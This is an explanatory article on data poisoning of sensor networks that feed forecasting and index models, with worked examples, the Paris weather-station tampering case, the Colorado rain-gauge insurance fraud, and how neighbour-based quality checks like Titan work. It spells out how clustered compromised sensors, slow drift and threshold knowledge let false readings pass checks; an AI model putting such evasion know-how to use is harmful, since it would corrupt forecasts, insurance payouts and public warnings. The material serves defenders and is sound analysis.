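# Data poisoning of sensor networks that feed machine-learning models: coordinated false readings, their detection, and the limits of checking neighbouring sensors against each other

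## From sensors to model inputs, and what an attacker controls

A sensor network is a set of measuring devices that send their readings to one place, where a computer combines them. Many machine-learning models take their inputs from such networks. Weather forecasts use temperatures from weather stations, flood warnings use rain gauges, and power companies' demand forecasts use electricity meters. Data poisoning means putting false readings into the network so that the model works from wrong numbers. An attacker who controls a few sensors may be able to do this without access to the model or the computer it runs on. The attacker can do more if those sensors are close together, because the usual check compares each reading with those nearby, which may also be false.

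### From thermometer to forecast

A model might forecast tonight's temperature for each district of a city using readings from weather stations. In each station, the warmth of the air changes an electrical property of a probe, and a circuit converts that into a number, such as 20.3 °C. The station sends the number, its identifier and the time to an aggregator, the computer that combines the readings into an average, a map or an estimate. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) describes a common layout in which sensors are grouped into clusters. The aggregator at the head of each cluster collects readings at intervals and sends only the combined value to a base station, which connects the network to the outside world.

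The combined value then enters a feature vector, the list of numbers that a model takes as its input. For the district forecast, the vector might be (20.1, 20.6, 55, 18), which gives this hour's average temperature, last hour's average, the humidity and the time of day. Weather services use a more elaborate method called data assimilation. They combine a short-range forecast with new observations to estimate the present state of the atmosphere on a grid, and the next forecast starts from that estimate.

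Either way, the individual readings are usually gone by the time the model runs. If six stations report 20 °C and a seventh reports 23 °C, the feature vector contains their average, 20.4, and no trace of the disagreement. Catching the seventh station means checking readings at the aggregator or earlier, or keeping the raw data. Aggregators have often been poorly equipped to do this. Rezvani and colleagues note that small devices with little computing power or battery mostly just took the average.

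### Noise, residuals and outliers

Even an honest sensor is slightly wrong. The textbook model writes the reading of station *i* as

x_i = T_i + e_i

where T_i is the true temperature at the station and e_i is noise, a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If the errors at different stations are independent, the error of an average over *n* stations has standard deviation σ/√n, which is one reason to install more stations than the map strictly needs.

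The true temperatures, unlike the errors, are spatially correlated, since two stations a kilometre apart usually have nearly the same weather. In their survey *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga (2010) also note that a reading resembles the same sensor's earlier readings, and that different quantities at one place, such as temperature and humidity, vary together. These correlations make a reading partly predictable. The residual is the difference between a reading x_i and the value x̂_i expected from the other data, r_i = x_i − x̂_i.

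A reading with a very large residual is an outlier. Zhang and colleagues cite a definition that counts a measurement as an outlier if it lies far outside the data's normal pattern. This definition does not specify where the normal pattern comes from. In most networks it comes from the sensors themselves, so an attacker who controls enough of them can influence what counts as normal.

Rezvani and colleagues print a few readings from the Intel Lab dataset, a public record of indoor temperatures. At one instant, eight sensors read 19.4, 19.4, 19.0, 18.6, 18.0, 22.2, 18.0 and 20.4 °C. The sixth sensor has a residual of about 3.2 °C, since the other seven average just under 19.0 °C. The eight readings are consistent with that sensor standing near a machine, but also with its battery running down, which according to Zhang and colleagues makes erroneous data much more likely.

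### Fault, event or attack

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of outliers into noise and errors, real events, and malicious attacks, and each calls for a different response. An operator should correct or discard a faulty reading, but should keep one caused by a forest fire, because the network exists to report such events. A system that treats every outlier as an error will discard that reading too. If the cause is an attack, the operator should find the sensors responsible and distrust everything else they have sent.

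The standard way to tell a fault from an event relies on spatial correlation. Faults tend to occur independently, while a fire or a heat burst raises the readings of neighbouring sensors together. A lone outlier is therefore probably a fault, and a cluster of outliers that agree is probably an event. This rule works well for accidental faults, but it is less reliable when they share a cause, such as a bad batch of instruments or a faulty software update.

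Illiano and Lupu (2015), in *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Wireless Sensor Networks*, warn that an attacker with several sensors can imitate a breakdown or fake an event, the two kinds of outlier that occur without an attack. In a coordinated attack, which much of the literature calls collusion, the attacker chooses false readings for several sensors so that they support each other. The rule above then counts the agreement between these readings as evidence that they are true.

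Bayes' rule gives the limit exactly. Write x for the whole set of readings. Then

P(attack | x) / P(event | x) = [P(x | attack) / P(x | event)] × [P(attack) / P(event)]

The first factor on the right measures how much better the readings fit an attack than an event. If the attacker copies an event so well that the readings are equally likely under both, that factor is 1 and the readings leave the odds unchanged. No test that uses only those readings can then help tell the attack from an event.

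Copying a real event perfectly is hard, though. An attacker who controls part of a network has to make the false event fit the honest readings around its edge, and can't control the weather that affects those readings. Illiano, Muñoz-González and Lupu, in *Don't fool me!*, report a method that separated malicious interference from faults in both simulated and real measurements. They also say that genuine events make the separation harder, especially when several happen at once. Illiano, Lupu and colleagues, in *Determining Resilience Gains from Anomaly Detection for Event Integrity*, report that anomaly detection can find serious threats provided that enough of the information is genuine. The amount needed depends on the network and the test.

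All three explanations are possible in a case from Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that on the evening of April 15, 2026, the temperature at the automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, when the afternoon's warmth was already fading. A similar spike had occurred on April 6. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world outcomes, used this station alone to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that a trader who had staked $119 on April 15 made $21,398.

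The station's own data could not easily distinguish tampering from natural warming. Humidity plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose, but relative humidity falls whenever air warms without taking up moisture, so a natural burst of warm, dry air would look much the same as a heat source held near the instrument. Other sources provided stronger evidence. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, NPR reported, and the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Météo-France, the national weather service, sent technicians to inspect the station and told DL News that its complaint to the airport police rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". In late April the police were still investigating and nobody had confirmed a cause.

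That path ended in a betting contract rather than a machine-learning model. The spike was easy to doubt because only one station was involved. If three or four nearby stations had also warmed by 5 °C in the same 12 minutes, comparing neighbours would have made the spike more credible. Polymarket has since moved its Paris bets to a device at Le Bourget airport, so the outcome still depends on one station.

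### What the attacker has and wants

A compromised sensor is one whose reported value the attacker chooses, by whatever method. Both the number and the position of compromised sensors matter. Ten compromised sensors scattered over a country each have uncompromised neighbours whose readings contradict theirs, but ten in one valley may have hardly any.

An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Rezvani and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the aggregation algorithm and its parameters, and in one of their scenarios the adversary also listens to the honest sensors before deciding what to report. Security researchers commonly make such generous assumptions on purpose, since a defence that relies on a secret design can fail once the design is known. Rezvani and colleagues do limit the attacker by assuming that the aggregator and the base station stay honest throughout. An attacker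 who knows less, for instance the rough location of the neighbouring stations but not the alarm limit, has to guess how large a false reading will pass. Knowing the machine-learning model helps in a different way, by showing the attacker which inputs are worth changing.

Most published attacks have one of two aims. Illiano and Lupu (2015), in *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Event Detection Wireless Sensor Networks*, consider networks that watch for fires, intruders or heart attacks. An attacker may fabricate an event to trigger an unnecessary response, or conceal a real one to prevent a response. (Illiano and colleagues call concealment "masking", a word that statisticians use for a different effect.) López-Valcarce and Romero (2017), in *Defending Surveillance Sensor Networks Against Data-Injection Attacks via Trusted Nodes*, found that an attacker can use false data from compromised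 sensors to make the chance of detecting an event arbitrarily low. They propose securing a small subset of the sensors. A trusted sensor is one that the defender has reason to believe the attacker cannot alter.

A slow bias is less noticeable. If a compromised thermometer drifts upward by 0.05 °C a day, each step is too small to distinguish from noise, but after 60 days the thermometer reads 3 °C too warm. Ageing instruments also drift, so even a defender who notices the error may send a repair crew without suspecting an attack.

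A false reading can also do damage at two times. In an input attack, it reaches a model that is already trained and changes the current output. Tonight's forecast comes out too warm, but forecasts recover once the sensors report correctly again. In training-data poisoning, the false reading stays in the archive from which a model later learns. If a forecast model is retrained next year on evenings when one district seemed 3 °C warmer than it was, it may keep predicting warm evenings there after every sensor has been repaired. A detector that sets its alarm limit from past residuals can learn the wrong limit in the same way. People use "poisoning" loosely for both attacks, and one campaign can easily combine them, since networks tend to store what they receive.

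### What encryption and signatures protect

Cryptography protects against some attackers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Authentication lets the aggregator check who sent it. Each station holds a secret key and attaches to every message a short code computed from the key and the reading. If someone changes a reading from 20.3 to 23.3 on the way, the code no longer matches and the aggregator rejects the message. An outsider without a key also cannot pose as a station.

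The code proves that the holder of the key sent this number, but not that the number is true. Rezvani and colleagues assume that an adversary who takes over a sensor gains access to everything stored in it, including its keys. The adversary can then send false readings with valid codes, and the aggregator's cryptographic checks will accept them. Steiner (2019), in *Monitoring the Health and Integrity of Wireless Sensor Networks*, criticises research that concentrates on securing the network's protocols or rating each sensor's reputation, because an adversary can take over a sensor with a high reputation without breaking any protocol. Steiner instead works on attestation, a remote check that a sensor is still running the software it should.

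Attestation can also miss an attack, because a reading can be falsified before it reaches any software. *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses*, a survey of attacks on sensor hardware, calls the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "a process that fundamentally cannot be authenticated". *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that some members of a weather forum guessed that a battery-powered hairdryer was used in the Paris case. If they guessed right, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it and the software ran as designed, so the reading could have carried a valid signature even though it did not reflect the weather in Paris.

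Giving each station its own key still limits an attacker. Someone who has taken over four stations can send false readings only in the name of those four. Without that limit, it would make little sense to count compromised sensors.

### The seven-station district

An invented example network has 50 weather stations, seven of them in one district. The true temperature everywhere in the district is 20 °C, and each station's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A compromised station reads 3 °C too high, at about 23 °C. The aggregator raises an alarm when a reading differs by more than 2 °C from the value expected from its neighbours.

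The 2 °C limit is sensible for honest data. If the expected value is the average of the other six stations, an honest station's residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 1/6), or 0.54 °C. Noise alone pushes the residual past the limit about once in 4,700 readings, or roughly once a month for seven stations reporting hourly. A single compromised station among six honest ones has a residual of about 3 °C and sets off the alarm 97% of the time.

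| Compromised stations, all in the district | Share of the network | Share of the district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 43% |
| 4 | 8% | 57% |
| 7 | 14% | 100% |

With four stations, the attacker controls 8% of the network but a majority of the district. A majority of the whole network would take 26. Of the 230,300 ways to pick four stations out of 50, only 35 put all four in the district, or one in 6,580. Four independent faults would therefore almost never all occur there, so an aggregator designed only for accidental faults can reasonably treat four warm readings from one district as warm weather.

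## How a few sensors shift a map or an average

The four compromised stations in the example make up 8% of the network and 57% of their district. The way the aggregator combines the readings determines which share matters, and for most methods a short formula gives the size of the shift.

### Weights

Most aggregators compute a weighted sum. The estimate at a place *p* is

M(p) = c(p) + w_1(p)·x_1 + w_2(p)·x_2 + … + w_n(p)·x_n

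where x_i is the reading of station *i* and w_i(p) is that station's weight at the place. The term c(p) covers anything that doesn't depend on the readings, such as a long-term average. Suppose the attacker adds a false offset d_i to each compromised station's reading. Subtract the honest estimate from the false one, and everything cancels except

shift(p) = Σ w_i(p)·d_i

with the sum running over the compromised stations only.

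In a plain average of the 50 stations, every weight is 1/50, so four stations reading 3 °C too high raise the average by 4 × 3 / 50, or 0.24 °C, which would change few decisions. In a plain average of the district's seven stations, each weight is 1/7, and the same four readings raise the result by 1.71 °C.

Offsets can also cancel. If the attacker controls four more stations in another seven-station district and makes them read 3 °C too low, the network average doesn't change, but the two district averages end up 3.4 °C further apart than they should be. An operator who watches only the network average would see no sign of the attack.

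The formula assumes that the weights stay the same whatever the stations report. A quality check that discards a station breaks this assumption, because the remaining stations gain weight.

### Interpolated maps

A map needs values at places that have no station. The simplest way to fill them in is inverse-distance weighting, which gives near stations more weight than far ones:

w_i = (1/r_i^q) / Σ (1/r_j^q)

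Here r_i is the distance from station *i* to the place, and the exponent *q* sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With *q* = 2, four stations at 2, 4, 4 and 8 km have weights of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A false +3 °C at the nearest station moves the estimate by 1.92 °C, and the same offset at the farthest moves it by 0.12 °C. An attacker would need to add that offset at 32 stations to shift the 50-station average by 1.92 °C.

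Optimal interpolation is more elaborate. It starts from a first guess, such as the normal value for the date, and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the readings and that guess. The weights come from covariances, which describe how strongly errors in the first guess at one place go along with errors at another. (Geologists use a close relative called kriging.) In matrix form the weights solve

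(B + R)·w = b

where B holds the covariances of the first guess's errors between stations, R holds the stations' noise variances, and b holds the covariances between each station and the place on the map.

A small case shows what this does. Stations A and B stand side by side, and station C is equally far from the target on the opposite side. Suppose the first guess has error variance 1 and each station has noise variance 0.25. The first guess's errors correlate at 0.6 between the target and any station, at 0.95 between A and B, and at 0.36 between C and either of the others. The equations are then

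1.25·w_A + 0.95·w_B + 0.36·w_C = 0.6

0.95·w_A + 1.25·w_B + 0.36·w_C = 0.6

0.36·w_A + 0.36·w_B + 1.25·w_C = 0.6

and the solution is 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.36 for C. A and B mostly repeat each other, so each counts for less. If both read 3 °C too high, the target moves by 1.29 °C, but an attacker who held A and C instead would move it by 1.71 °C. Optimal interpolation therefore gives some protection against a tight cluster. The price is that an isolated station gets a large weight, and an isolated station is also the one with the fewest neighbours to contradict it.

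Chen, Shi and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing objective techniques for gauge-based analyses of global daily precipitation*, compared optimal interpolation with two distance-based methods on rain gauges around the world. They withheld some gauges and tested how well each method predicted their readings. Optimal interpolation did best in almost every region and season. However, the test measured accuracy without falsified readings, so it provides little evidence of how well the methods resist them.

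### A district estimate that includes a forecast

Many systems also have a forecast to set against the readings. Suppose the forecast for the district has error variance 1 (in °C squared) and each of the district's *m* stations has error variance 0.25, the square of the 0.5 °C noise. If all these errors are independent, the most precise combination weights each source by one over its variance. Each station then counts 4 and the forecast counts 1, so a station's share of the total is

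4 / (4m + 1) = 1 / (m + 0.25)

With *k* stations reading 3 °C too high, the estimate moves by

shift = k·3 / (m + 0.25)

| Compromised stations (k) | Stations in the district (m) | Share of the 50-station network | Shift of the network average | Shift of the district estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2% | 0.06 °C | 0.41 °C |
| 4 | 7 | 8% | 0.24 °C | 1.66 °C |
| 4 | 4 | 8% | 0.24 °C | 2.82 °C |
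| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.06 °C | 2.40 °C |

An operator can infer almost nothing about the last column from the attacker's share of the whole network. One compromised station that is the only one in its district does more harm there than four compromised stations among seven. The harm depends on the attacker's share of the stations that carry weight at that place, which can be large after a single compromise where coverage is sparse. A check that wrongly discards the three honest stations would also increase that share, turning the second row of the table into the third.

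With seven stations, the forecast has a weight of only about 3%, so it does little to offset false readings. A much better forecast, with an error variance of 0.05 instead of 1, would reduce the shift caused by four false stations out of seven to 1.0 °C.

The estimate's stated uncertainty does not reveal the shift either, because this method calculates it from the assumed variances and not from the readings. The error variance of the combined value is 1/(4m + 1). With seven stations the standard error would be 0.19 °C, but the four false readings have moved the estimate by almost nine times that.

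Sparse coverage is common. Chen and colleagues put the typical distance between rain gauges at about 30 km in the contiguous United States and 500 km in tropical Africa. In their tests, estimates from optimal interpolation correlated with readings from withheld gauges at 0.81 for the United States and 0.38 for Africa. Maps of sparse regions are thus less accurate to begin with, and each gauge has more influence on them.

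Data assimilation spreads that influence further. It corrects the forecast both at each station and around it, because a forecast that is too cold in one place is probably too cold nearby. With the same variances, a lone station reading 3 °C too high raises the estimate at its own position by 2.4 °C. At a grid point where the forecast's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those at the station, the estimate rises by 1.2 °C, even if that point lies in another district.

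The error also carries forward, because the next forecast starts from the shifted estimate. If nothing corrected it, that forecast would be 2.4 °C too warm at the station, and the same false reading would differ from it by only 0.6 °C, making the attack look less suspicious than in the first round. The effect is usually weaker in a real atmosphere, because wind moves the false warmth away and uncompromised stations downwind pull the estimate back. A machine-learning model that uses the map as input may amplify or dampen the remaining shift.

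### Medians, trimmed means and the breakdown point

One false reading can shift an average by any amount. Statisticians compare estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false values that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. With seven readings, the breakdown point is one in seven for the average and four in seven for the median, the middle reading. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is two in seven if it drops one reading at each end, and three in seven if it drops two.

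Suppose the district's seven readings before the attack are 19.3, 19.6, 19.8, 20.0, 20.2, 20.4 and 20.7 °C, and the attacker adds 3 °C to the readings of 20.0, 20.4, 19.6 and 20.2, in that order.

| False readings | Mean | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
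| 2 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 22.6 |

With up to three false readings out of seven, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. With four, it is the least accurate of the methods compared, because the middle reading is now false and the three honest readings no longer affect it. Switching from the mean to the median therefore helps a lot when a minority of the readings are false, but makes the estimate worse when most of them are.

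A median over all 50 stations would hold until 25 were false, but the forecast for one district needs a local value. A local median uses fewer stations, so it takes fewer false ones to break it. Weighting lowers that number further, because a weighted median breaks down when false stations hold half the weight. In the inverse-distance example, the nearest station holds 64% of the weight, so it can corrupt the median by itself.

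The median also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. With normally distributed noise in a large network, its standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's. It can also be badly misleading for rainfall. If a thunderstorm drops 30 and 45 mm on two gauges out of seven and misses the other five, the median is zero and would not trigger a flood warning.

### The rain-gauge fraud in Colorado and Kansas

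The clearest real case of people falsifying a sensor network's readings for profit involved rain gauges. In February 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado announced in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers of Springfield, Colorado, would pay more than $6.5 million for defrauding federal crop insurance. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers covered or damaged rain gauges so that the official record showed less rain than had fallen, which made the offsets in the readings negative.

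The gauges stood in small towns and open country on both sides of the Colorado-Kansas line. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* names Springfield, Walsh, La Junta, Ordway and Ellicott in Colorado, and Syracuse, Coolidge and Elkhart in Kansas. Prosecutors also identify one in Lamar, Colorado. The first plea agreement, by Jagers's son Trey, covered at least eight gauges and 14 occasions on which government employees noted damage, according to 9NEWS's *How a farmer's crime with pie pans led to a federal felony*. AgWeb gives a higher count of at least 16 stations.

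The insurance was based on a rainfall index run by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) describes the method. The agency divides the country into a grid of cells a quarter of a degree on each side, about 28 km from north to south. For each cell and each two-month period, it compares the rainfall estimate with the long-term average, which counts as 100. A farmer chooses a coverage level, and the policy pays if the index falls below that percentage of normal, without anyone inspecting the crop. AgWeb reports that the group used a related plan called Annual Forage, which the agency's *Rainfall Index* page lists among the plans that use the same index.

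The rainfall estimates came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose Climate Prediction Center describes the steps in *A Conceptual Description of the CPC Gauge Analysis Procedure* (2021). For each point on a fine grid, the procedure selects four to ten nearby gauges. It subtracts the normal rainfall for the date from each gauge's report, combines the differences by optimal interpolation and adds back the normal value at the point. It then averages the points in each cell to get the cell's value.

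According to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology* (2017), the estimate for a cell uses at least the four reporting stations closest to its centre, and these will probably lie outside the cell. The Colorado Sun reported instead that every cell has at least four reliable stations of its own. Under USDA's description, one gauge serves several cells. NOAA sets its initial search distance to take in seven gauges on average. With gauges about 30 km apart, that is a radius of roughly 45 km, which covers the area of about ten cells. A single blocked gauge could lower the index in all of them, though by very different amounts.

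Suppose a cell normally gets 60 mm of rain in a two-month period and does so this year, so its index should be 100. Its four gauges have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the two nearest gauges, with a combined weight of 0.7, miss a single 20 mm storm, the cell's estimated rainfall falls by 20 × 0.7, or 14 mm. The index drops to 77, and a policy with 80% coverage pays out. NOAA receives reports from 8,000 to 9,000 gauges in the contiguous United States, so even AgWeb's 16 stations would be about 0.2% of the network.

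Some of the false readings also made each other more plausible. Syracuse and Coolidge are 15 miles apart, and AgWeb, citing the plea documents, reports blocked gauges in both towns on successive days, March 28 and 29, 2017. A reading of zero is unremarkable in a county that gets about 16 inches of rain a year, and zeros from two neighbouring gauges look like a dry day.

NOAA ran automatic checks, including a comparison with neighbouring gauges. In August 2017, two months after the scheme's official end, the USDA Risk Management Agency also listed a radar check for false zeros, mostly for stations with volunteer observers. If that check was already running during the scheme, it did not stop the payments. According to the NOAA Climate Prediction Center, meteorologists did not start comparing the finished maps with radar by hand until January 2019.

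Two agencies noticed the pattern separately. At the National Weather Service office in Pueblo, staff watched storms on radar pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and technicians kept filing strange repair reports. Jennifer Stark, who ran the office, told the Colorado Sun that she and her staff first suspected the equipment and "it really did not occur" to them that people were responsible. USDA's insurance staff had seen unusually large payouts, especially in Baca County, where Springfield lies. Someone from USDA visited the Pueblo office in early 2017, and the two agencies compared what they had seen.

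The group still collected about $3 million by the end of June 2017, the Sun reported. The index had no obvious way to account for doubts about a gauge. Under the plan's terms, NOAA's data are "conclusively presumed to be accurate", and the USDA Risk Management Agency does not alter them. Nor does it receive a list of the stations used to calculate each value.

A low index also triggers payments to everyone insured in the cell for that period, and farmers don't have to file a claim, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Pasture, Rangeland, Forage* page. AgWeb, citing USDA, reports that Colorado producers received $8.52 million from Annual Forage policies in 2017 through suspicious gauge readings, with about $3.54 million going to the Baca County group. The other $5 million or so went to policyholders outside the group, who could have been paid without knowing why. A suspicious payment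 was therefore weak evidence against any one farmer, and investigators had to avoid accusing innocent ones. Mark Fox, a farmhand who had tampered with gauges for Esch and then tried to extort money from him, later became a whistleblower and helped the investigators.

Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty and went to prison, Esch for two months and Jagers for six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. Trey Jagers received three years' probation. Fox died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and his estate received about $500,000 of the settlement. It is unclear how long the tampering lasted. Fox said it had begun by 2010, and according to 9NEWS's report on Trey Jagers's plea agreement, the conspiracy continued until September 2021.

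The index is a fixed formula, not a machine-learning model, and the fraud exploited its weights. A model that took the same gridded rainfall as input would have received the same false drought signal, and NOAA used these data for drought assessments and soil-moisture forecasts as well as insurance. False gauge readings may also corrupt the evidence an operator would use to detect such an attack because, as Chen and colleagues point out, radar and satellite estimates of rainfall need gauges for calibration.

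Experts disagree about how much the gaps harmed the climate record. Stark told AgWeb that the group had permanently changed it. Russ Schumacher, Colorado's state climatologist, told 9NEWS that the missing data had no significant effect on the official record, though the affected stations had lost their long, consistent series. Both can be right, since a gap with little effect on the state's record may still substantially affect a model trained on one station's history.

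The USDA Office of Inspector General (2023) later found suspicious readings from gauges in two states and treated tampering as a continuing risk. In *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations*, it told the Risk Management Agency to work with NOAA on quality controls designed to account for possible payments based on tampered gauges.

In April 2026 the USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced that it would move the index to data from another part of NOAA, the National Centers for Environmental Information. The pasture plan was due to switch in August 2026, and Annual Forage follows in April 2027. The agency cited easier access to the data, better support and the possibility of adding stations. NOAA NCEI's *USDA Gridded Data* (2026) explains that each cell's value is now the unweighted average of the finer grid values inside it. A single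 gauge can still influence many of those values at once. Extra stations near Baca County would reduce the weight of each existing gauge there.

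## How readings are checked against neighbouring sensors

Comparing each rain gauge with its neighbours, as NOAA does, is an ordinary precaution. Almost every institute working with weather observations has automatic checks or is developing them, according to *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations* (Båserud, Lussana and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes Titan, the program the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) uses to check the temperature readings behind the forecasts on Yr, a popular weather website. *CrowdQC+* (2021), by researchers in Germany, presents a similar program that needs no official stations for reference. Both programs can handle readings from thousands of citizen weather stations, which private owners set up at home and connect to the internet.

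The developers wanted these checks to catch unintentional errors, such as readings from a thermometer hanging in the sun. The checks also catch many attackers who act alone.

### From the range check to the isolation check

Titan runs its checks in sequence and excludes a reading that fails one check from the later ones. The first few checks concern the station more than the weather. Titan compares the station's stated elevation with a terrain map and looks for missing data. CrowdQC+ removes stations with identical coordinates, because their owners usually let the software estimate the location from their internet address.

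A range check then rejects impossible values. MET Norway accepts temperatures from −50 to 40 °C. On a July day in 2019, when the temperature in Oslo was around 30 °C, this check rejected readings above 40 °C from about ten stations there. Titan can also apply a narrower range for each month, but that may reject real extremes, and MET Norway did not use the option.

A jump check compares a reading with the same station's previous one. Titan had no jump check in 2020, and Båserud and colleagues call its lack of tests over time a limitation. The developers of CrowdQC+ used one on the professional stations that served as their benchmark. It rejected changes of more than 6 °C between readings five minutes apart, 10 °C at 15 minutes or 20 °C at an hour. Another test flagged an instrument as stuck if it repeated the same value for two hours in five-minute data. Jump limits have to be wide because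 real weather can change quickly, so an attacker can move a reading by 3 °C at once, or move it slowly, and the changes will pass the check.

The buddy check is the first to use the neighbours. Titan draws a square box around the station, takes the other stations inside it and calculates

z_i = |x_i − m_i| / s_i

where m_i is the average of the neighbours' readings and s_i is their standard deviation. Since air is usually colder higher up, Titan first adjusts each reading to the tested station's elevation, at 6.5 °C per kilometre. MET Norway uses a 3 km box with at least four neighbours and flags a temperature when z_i is above 2, a limit the developers found by trial and error. It runs the check twice, leaving out in the second round whatever failed in the first, so that one bad station is less likely to bring down the good ones beside it.

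CrowdQC+ replaces the average with the median and the standard deviation with Qn, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. By default it requires five neighbours within 3 km. It rejects readings in the top and bottom 5% of the assumed distribution, so it will reject about one genuine reading in ten even when everything works as intended.

Next, Titan can compare the reading with a single forecast or radar map, or with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same hour. The ensemble version flags readings that lie too far outside the spread of the forecasts. False neighbours can't directly support each other in this step, though a forecast that started from their earlier readings may already contain part of the error. Båserud and colleagues include the step in their trial settings for rain, but not in the temperature settings that they list. The rain settings flag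 a gauge that reports less than 0.1 mm where the radar shows at least 0.3 mm, or less than half the radar's amount when the radar shows more than 5 mm. A covered rain gauge in Colorado would probably have failed such a test in any substantial storm.

Radar comparisons also produce false alarms. During a thunderstorm over Oslo in August 2019, rainfall varied from 0 to 42 mm within a few kilometres. The radar map had a resolution of 3 km, too coarse to follow the storm's edge, and the check flagged some gauges whose readings of no rain were probably correct.

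### Predicting each station from the others

The spatial consistency test is a more careful buddy check. It hides the reading under test and predicts it from the other stations by optimal interpolation, the method described earlier for filling in maps. Statisticians call this leave-one-out prediction. In simplified form,

x̂_i = b_i + Σ w_j·(x_j − b_j)

with the sum running over the other stations. Here b is a background value, which for temperature comes from a curve of temperature against elevation fitted to the stations in the area, and w_j is the weight of station *j*. The test then calculates a score,

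score_i = (x_i − x̂_i)² / (v_i + u_i)

where v_i is the error variance of the reading and u_i that of the prediction. Titan flags the reading if the score is above a limit.

Dividing by the variances makes the test more lenient where stations are sparse, because the prediction is less precise there and u_i is larger. Suppose the limit is 12. If the two variances add up to 0.29, as they roughly would in the seven-station district, the test flags differences above 1.9 °C. If they add up to 2, a false reading can differ from the prediction by 4.9 °C and still pass.

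The limit also depends on who runs the station. MET Norway allows a score of 12 for official stations that meet the World Meteorological Organization's standards. For all others, it allows 4 if the reading is too warm and 8 if it is too cold, because citizen stations often overheat in the sun. The square roots of these limits give the allowed error in standard deviations, which is about 3.5 for an official station and only 2 for a citizen station that reads too warm. The looser limit for official stations makes sense for accidental errors, since their instruments are better. But an attacker who takes over an official station can falsify its reading by more before the check rejects it, and that reading also gets more weight in the predictions for neighbouring stations.

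Another test, meant mainly for rain, looks for holes in the map, such as one or two dry gauges in a wide area of rain. It flags the stations in a hole only if there are fewer than a set number of them, so an attacker who controls enough neighbouring gauges could avoid being flagged.

Titan ends with the isolation check. It flags a temperature station that has fewer than five neighbours within 15 km and 200 m of elevation, meaning that its readings can't be checked against neighbours, and the user decides whether to keep it. Official stations of the best category are exempt. A rain gauge needs three neighbours within 25 km. If gauges are about 30 km apart, as in the contiguous United States, a typical gauge has about two neighbours within that distance. CrowdQC+ removes isolated stations unless the user asks to keep them, which avoids unverified readings but leaves some places with no data.

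### One false station among seven

In the seven-station district, suppose the attacker controls one station and raises its reading from 20.0 to 23.0 °C. The other six read 19.3, 19.6, 19.8, 20.2, 20.4 and 20.7 °C. The false reading is 3 °C above their median of 20.0 °C, so it sets off the district's 2 °C alarm. The standard checks, each applied alone, give the following results.

| Check | Limit | Result for the false reading |
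|---|---|---|
| Range check | −50 to 40 °C | Passes |
| Jump check | 6 °C in five minutes | Passes, with a jump of 3 °C |
| Buddy check | 2 standard deviations | Flagged, at 5.7 |
| Spatial consistency test | Score of 4 or 12 | Flagged, at about 31 |
| Isolation check | At least five neighbours | Passes, with six |

The two checks that compare the station with its neighbours catch the false reading easily, and the others have no reason to object to it. (The calculation assumes that all seven stations are close enough together to count as neighbours.)

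The buddy check can also flag honest stations. With the honest reading of 20.0 restored and the same limit of two standard deviations, it flags both the coldest station and the warmest, although each is only 0.8 °C from the average of the others. Six readings give a poor estimate of the spread, here 0.4 °C instead of the true 0.5. With normally distributed noise, this rule would flag a given honest station in the district about 12% of the time. The fixed 2 °C limit almost never does, but setting it requires knowing the noise level in advance.

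### Why a three-sigma rule never fires on seven readings

Titan leaves the tested station out of the average and standard deviation. If that station were included, the common rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean could never flag a reading in a group of seven, however extreme the false value.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose one of *n* readings is higher than the average of the others by an amount *d*. Including it pulls the overall mean up by d/n, so its distance from that mean is

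d − d/n = d·(n − 1)/n

It also inflates the standard deviation. Even if all the other readings are identical, the sample standard deviation of the whole group is d/√n, and any spread among the others makes it larger. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

z ≤ (n − 1)/√n

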